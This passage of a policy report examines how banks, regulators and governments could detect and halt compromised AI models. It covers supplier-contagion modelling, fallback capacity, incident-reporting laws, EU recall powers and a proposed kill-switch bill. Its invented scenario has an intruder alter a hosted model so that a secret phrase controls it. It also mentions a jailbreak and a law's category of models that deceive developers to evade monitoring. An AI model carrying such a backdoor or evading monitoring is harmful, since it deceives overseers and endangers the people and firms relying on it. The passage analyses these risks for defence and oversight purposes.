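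At the peak of the runs that began with a top supplier, 43 of the 60 suppliers were compromised. The $1.6 trillion loss therefore comes from a compromise of most of the industry, and none of the real breaches in this report came close to that scale. Sharing a customer is also a weak reason for an attack to spread from one supplier to another. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, got in through a scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran. Leytes concedes that real attacks spread through shared code and login systems.

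The link from impairment to credit losses is just as questionable. A bank with faulty fraud screening may still repay its loans on time, but in the model its lenders start losing money once its impairment reaches 0.40. The direction of the result is plausible, since a supplier with more customers can harm more of them. However, the dollar figures are not a sound basis for a decision.

### Repair speed is in the model, but disconnection is not

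The only response the model includes is the supplier's own repair. Doubling the repair time raised the mean loss by 45%. Leytes tested repair times from a quarter of the usual length to three times as long, and found that each extra day of delay impairs more banks than the day before. Doubling the time added 24 impaired banks, so under this pattern, cutting it to a quarter should spare at most about 18 of the original 128.

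No bank in the model can disconnect from a supplier, so the results cannot show whether a pause would help or what it would cost. The model would need at least four additions:

- a date on which each bank disconnects, after which that supplier can no longer harm it
- the daily harm of working without the service, and a fallback with limited capacity
- separate treatment of outages, altered models and stolen data, which the model combines although disconnecting helps with each to a different degree
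- late detection and false alarms, so that some banks disconnect too late and others leave a sound supplier.

Researchers could then run each attack with and without a disconnection and compare the losses to estimate how much harm a halt prevents. They could also simulate false alarms to estimate the losses that a halt causes when there is no attack.

Both estimates matter in the three-bank example. If Bank 1 disconnects after the first day, when its impairment is 0.25, and each day without the service adds 0.05, its impairment reaches 0.55 after six days. Bank 3 then loses $6.05 billion and fails on day 7 instead of day 3. If Bank 1 gets a working substitute within five days, Bank 3 survives. Disconnecting delays the failure, but a bank still needs a working service before the delay ends, and Change Healthcare's payment platform took 23 days to return.

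### What financial authorities know about dependence on a few suppliers

The model requires much more data on banks' AI suppliers than are available. The best real data come from surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, summarises them in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The top three model providers accounted for 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses, up from 17%.

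These figures support the concern about concentration, but they also suggest that a compromise in 2024 would have done less damage than the simulated one. Firms rated only about 16% of their AI uses supplied by outsiders as highly material to their business. That share may have risen since, because banks have been adopting AI faster.

The Financial Stability Board also surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many collected data on banks' use of outside AI suppliers, but few assessed how critical each service was, and there was little evidence that any had studied in depth how easily banks could replace a service. The lack of research on replacement matters most for a pause, because the harm from disconnecting a service depends on what can replace it.

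A 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the Financial Stability Board, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices in real markets. This suggests that losing one AI service can affect many traders at once, though it is far from evidence of bank failures.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that disruption at a few important providers could create systemic risks (Payment Expert, 2025, *Bank of England deep dives into AI’s financial stability risks*). By August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, was urging financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

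The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, recommends an exit plan for important uses of AI, such as switching to another supplier or returning to manual work. It also encourages joint exercises with suppliers. The final version came out in October and is voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

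### When every bank has the same fallback

An exit plan can work for each bank alone but fail when all the banks use it at once. Suppose three AI suppliers each handle 100 requests a second and have capacity for 130. Supplier 1 serves 100 banks that each send one request a second, and those banks all name Supplier 2 as their fallback. If one bank tests its plan, Supplier 2's load rises from 100 to 101 requests a second and the test succeeds.

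Then someone compromises Supplier 1, and all 100 banks switch to Supplier 2, which now receives 200 requests a second and can answer 130. After a minute, 4,200 requests are waiting. Software that gets no answer often sends its request again, which makes the queue longer. Unless Supplier 2 limits requests from the new banks, its original customers wait in the same queue, so a halt meant to protect one group of banks also interrupts service for another.

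Splitting the banks between the two remaining suppliers would help but not enough, because each supplier would receive 150 requests a second. With 30% spare capacity each, it takes four suppliers to absorb the customers of a fifth supplier of the same size. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* from October 2025, members listed capacity constraints and dependence on a few providers among the main risks.

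Overload fits the first equation in Leytes's model better than hacking does. Sharing customers doesn't make two suppliers particularly likely to infect each other with malware, but when one stops operating, its customers move to the other. If Supplier 2 fails under the load, both groups of banks may turn to Supplier 3.

Even a fallback with enough capacity brings a new risk, because more banks then depend on one model. If that model misjudges a certain kind of loan or misses a certain kind of fraud, all those banks make the same mistake at once.

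Banks can't see this problem on their own because they don't know which fallback suppliers the others have chosen. Supervisors could find it by collecting every bank's exit plan, adding up the demand that would move to each supplier, and comparing the total with that supplier's spare capacity. The Financial Stability Board already suggests that authorities combine data across firms to measure concentration, and that data could include the firms' fallback suppliers. Where demand would exceed capacity, some banks could pay to reserve capacity, and others could plan to move only urgent work, such as fraud checks on payments, and leave their customer chatbots offline.

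## Who must be told, and who can order a halt

Bank supervisors can demand exit plans because the law gives them authority over banks, but governments have much less authority over the companies that supply AI. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the United States and the European Union require few companies to report a compromised model. Only the EU has an AI-specific power to take a model off the market.

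### One event under three laws

Suppose an inference provider (the host) serves 2,000 companies and runs a copy of a leading model that another company developed. An intruder breaks in and alters the host's copy so that it obeys anyone who types a secret phrase. The host discovers the change on day 1, and nobody knows of any injury.

The main American rules in force are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The host did not train the model, so it has no duty to report.

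The developer has no duty either, because altered weights count as an incident only if the alteration results in death or bodily injury. None of the law's three other kinds of incident fits: harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring.

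SB 53 also has a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it covers only events that already meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, the deadline doesn't apply to an altered model that poses such a risk until the model has hurt someone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has to report under it yet. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's, so the host and the developer would have no duty to report in New York either.

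An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill also covered theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments made it easier to comply in both states, but they removed the provision most useful for catching a compromise early.

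The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so the rule again doesn't cover the host. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights. Altered weights probably qualify, although a developer could argue that a break-in at another company is not a breach of its own model.

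| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
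| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Altered weights at the host, no known injury | No duty | No duty, even once the law applies | Probably a duty for the developer, if it signed the code; none for the host |

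An inference provider in Europe may still have to report under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which requires cloud services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

### When the clock starts, and who hears

Now suppose the altered model gives a clinic a wrong dose on day 3, a patient is hurt, and the developer learns of this on day 10. Its report is due by day 25 in California and, once New York's law applies, by day 13 there. If the developer also discovers an imminent risk of death, it must report by day 11. The host has known about the alteration since day 1 but has no duty under either law.

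Even a prompt report to the state would not reach the 2,000 companies. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and does not require the developer to tell customers. The state may pass a report to other agencies, and from January 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. The companies therefore still depend on their contracts with the host for notice.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that accepts reports from the public as well as developers, so the host or one of its customers could report voluntarily. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

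SB 53 also lets large developers bind themselves to do more than the law requires. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. If a developer promised in its framework to report any altered copy within a day, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise.

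A reporting duty designed for shared compromises would fall on the company that runs the shared component, since it usually finds out first. The duty would apply once an outsider could alter the component, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the company would have to notify its customers as well as the state. The threshold for reporting an incident could be based on the number of customers.

New York is preparing to enforce its narrower law. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state planned to start registering developers in November. PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026) adds that the attorney general has set up a unit to lead enforcement. The federal government may challenge such laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to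 contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and the White House told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. If a provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

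The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. These steps give officials better evidence than they had when they halted Fable 5, but the steps take time, and the article has no emergency timetable.

In the invented event, the power also applies to the wrong company. The Commission could make its request to the developer, whose original model is sound, but the host is running the altered copy.

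### A trade law used as a recall

The United States had no recall law for AI in June 2026, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led to a complete halt only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Otherwise, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans, and any American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The nationality checks some lawyers now recommend would therefore make export controls less effective for stopping a model in an emergency.

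Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues the episode shows the need for a proper law. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he calls export controls a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a global shutdown. He points out that American agencies can already order or oversee recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

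Aviation is a closer comparison, because every aircraft of one type can share a fault. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after approving changes to the software and pilot training. The regulator already had the legal authority, engineers who understood the aircraft and a process for approving repairs. It still waited three days after the second crash for data linking the two crashes. Airlines could use other types of aircraft during the grounding, though they cancelled many flights.

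A legal power to halt could also apply to several developers at once, without the antitrust risk they would face if they agreed to pause together.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

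The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day.

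| | EU AI Act | Export controls, as used in June | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Whom the order can reach | The model's provider | The company supplying the model to foreigners | Companies that offer a very large model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Steps short of withdrawal | Risk reduction measures, restricted availability | A licence or an exemption for named organisations | Cutting off users, slowing the model, disabling a capability, moving to a backup |
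| How the halt ends | No fixed period | "Until further notice" | No end date in the bill |

Unlike SB 53, this bill could apply to a large host, because it covers companies that operate a model as well as those that train one. Its list of incidents does not include tampering by an outsider, but the altered model's behavior might count as a loss of control, since the model would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A host earning less than $500 million from the model would be exempt, even if it served all 2,000 companies.

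The bill would probably not have authorised the June halt that Lieu uses to argue for it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5. An emergency order also requires an incident to have already occurred, so a credible warning would not be enough. In the comparison of p × h with c, the bill allows an order only when p is close to 1, however large h is. A power to order a brief, narrow restriction on weaker evidence would be more useful against a compromise that is still spreading.

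### Objections to giving officials the switch

A government could use such a power against companies it dislikes. After the June order, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, described "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security. Under the bill, a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss would make the decision. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, though the bill sets no deadline for the court.

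An order would be harder to misuse if it expired after, say, seven days unless officials renewed it. To renew it, officials could be required to show a judge their evidence and state what the company must repair. This would also supply the restart condition that both the June order and the bill lack.

Weak evidence is a problem even when officials act in good faith. Just Security recounts that in January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden-era order directing the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. When the government halted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had a voluntary arrangement that was ten days old. To use a legal power to halt models well, officials need a body that tests models continuously. Two days before the halt order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts.

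Much of the disruption from halting a model falls on the users who depend on it, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill raised concerns about business continuity. The bill requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. It does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident.

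Customers can partly prepare for this. Greenberg Traurig advises them to check whether their software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model, and whether an alias or fallback setting still points to a suspended model. An alias is a general name, such as "latest", that a supplier can point at different models.

An order should also name the right target, which in the invented event is the host's copy of the model. The developer's other customers have a sound model and do not need a halt. The host must first lock the intruder out. It can then compare its copy's digital fingerprint with the one the developer issued, load a clean copy and restart, perhaps within hours. An order that named the model itself would interrupt everyone using it and take much longer to reverse.

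Some critics reject a mandatory switch altogether, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. One good reason for caution is that a switch that can halt a model everywhere is itself a shared component, so an intruder who took control of it could cut off hospitals and security teams at once. Requiring two people in separate organisations to approve a complete shutdown would reduce that risk, while one person could still restrict a single feature.

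### AI that no company may disable

On June 5, 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic's models, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the military and intelligence agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify AI that personnel depend on for missions "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

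It is unclear how much those last words cover. In the memorandum they follow "materially modify", so they could be read strictly to mean that approval matters only for modifications and that a company must never be able to disable the system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. The difference matters to a supplier because under this looser reading it can keep a way to disable the system and ask permission to use it.

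The government's reason for the rule is understandable. Without it, a supplier could stop a military operation by changing its mind about a contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Just Security that the memorandum is a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the choices that contractors build into it. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments, although it wants no supplier to be able to cut off the United States.

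The memorandum binds companies only through their contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a clause that forbade a supplier from disclosing an incident could override the supplier's duty to report it in California.

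### Complying and still halting a compromised model

Suppose one of the host's 2,000 customers is a contractor that plans deliveries for the army, and the host wants to disconnect everyone from the altered model. If the host's contract contains the strict form of the clause, the host is not supposed to be able to disconnect the contractor. If it contains the looser form, the host needs approval first and may not know whom to call.

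Leaving the altered model running would not satisfy the memorandum either. The rule also applies to adversaries, and an intruder who knows the secret phrase already controls a system the army depends on. The memorandum separately requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not settle who takes that action when the supplier discovers the problem.

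Under the strict reading, the military has to run its own copy on its own computers, with its own switch to halt it. The supplier can then halt the model for everyone else and send the military its evidence, and an officer decides whether to halt the remaining copy. This protects the military from the supplier and from a break-in at the host. It does not help if someone altered the weights before the developer delivered them, because the military's copy would have the same fault. The military's staff would also need enough access to the supplier's findings to decide quickly.

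Under the looser reading, the government could approve a halt in advance. The contract would list specific evidence, such as a fingerprint that does not match the developer's original, and authorise the supplier to disconnect the altered copy as soon as it finds that evidence. This would be a written trigger of the kind O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, with the addition that the customer has agreed to it. For less certain evidence, the supplier would call a duty officer who can approve a halt at any hour.

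Either arrangement needs a fallback. The memorandum already tells agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, so the army could keep a second supplier's model ready on separate computers. Replacing the altered model with an older version might count as a material modification, so the contract should also authorize that step in advance.

The parties must also agree on what happens if the duty officer doesn't answer. For delivery planning, the supplier might disconnect the model after 15 minutes, because staff can plan by hand for a while. For a system that warns of incoming missiles, the safer default may be to keep it running, tell its operators that they can't rely on it, and have them check every warning against another source.
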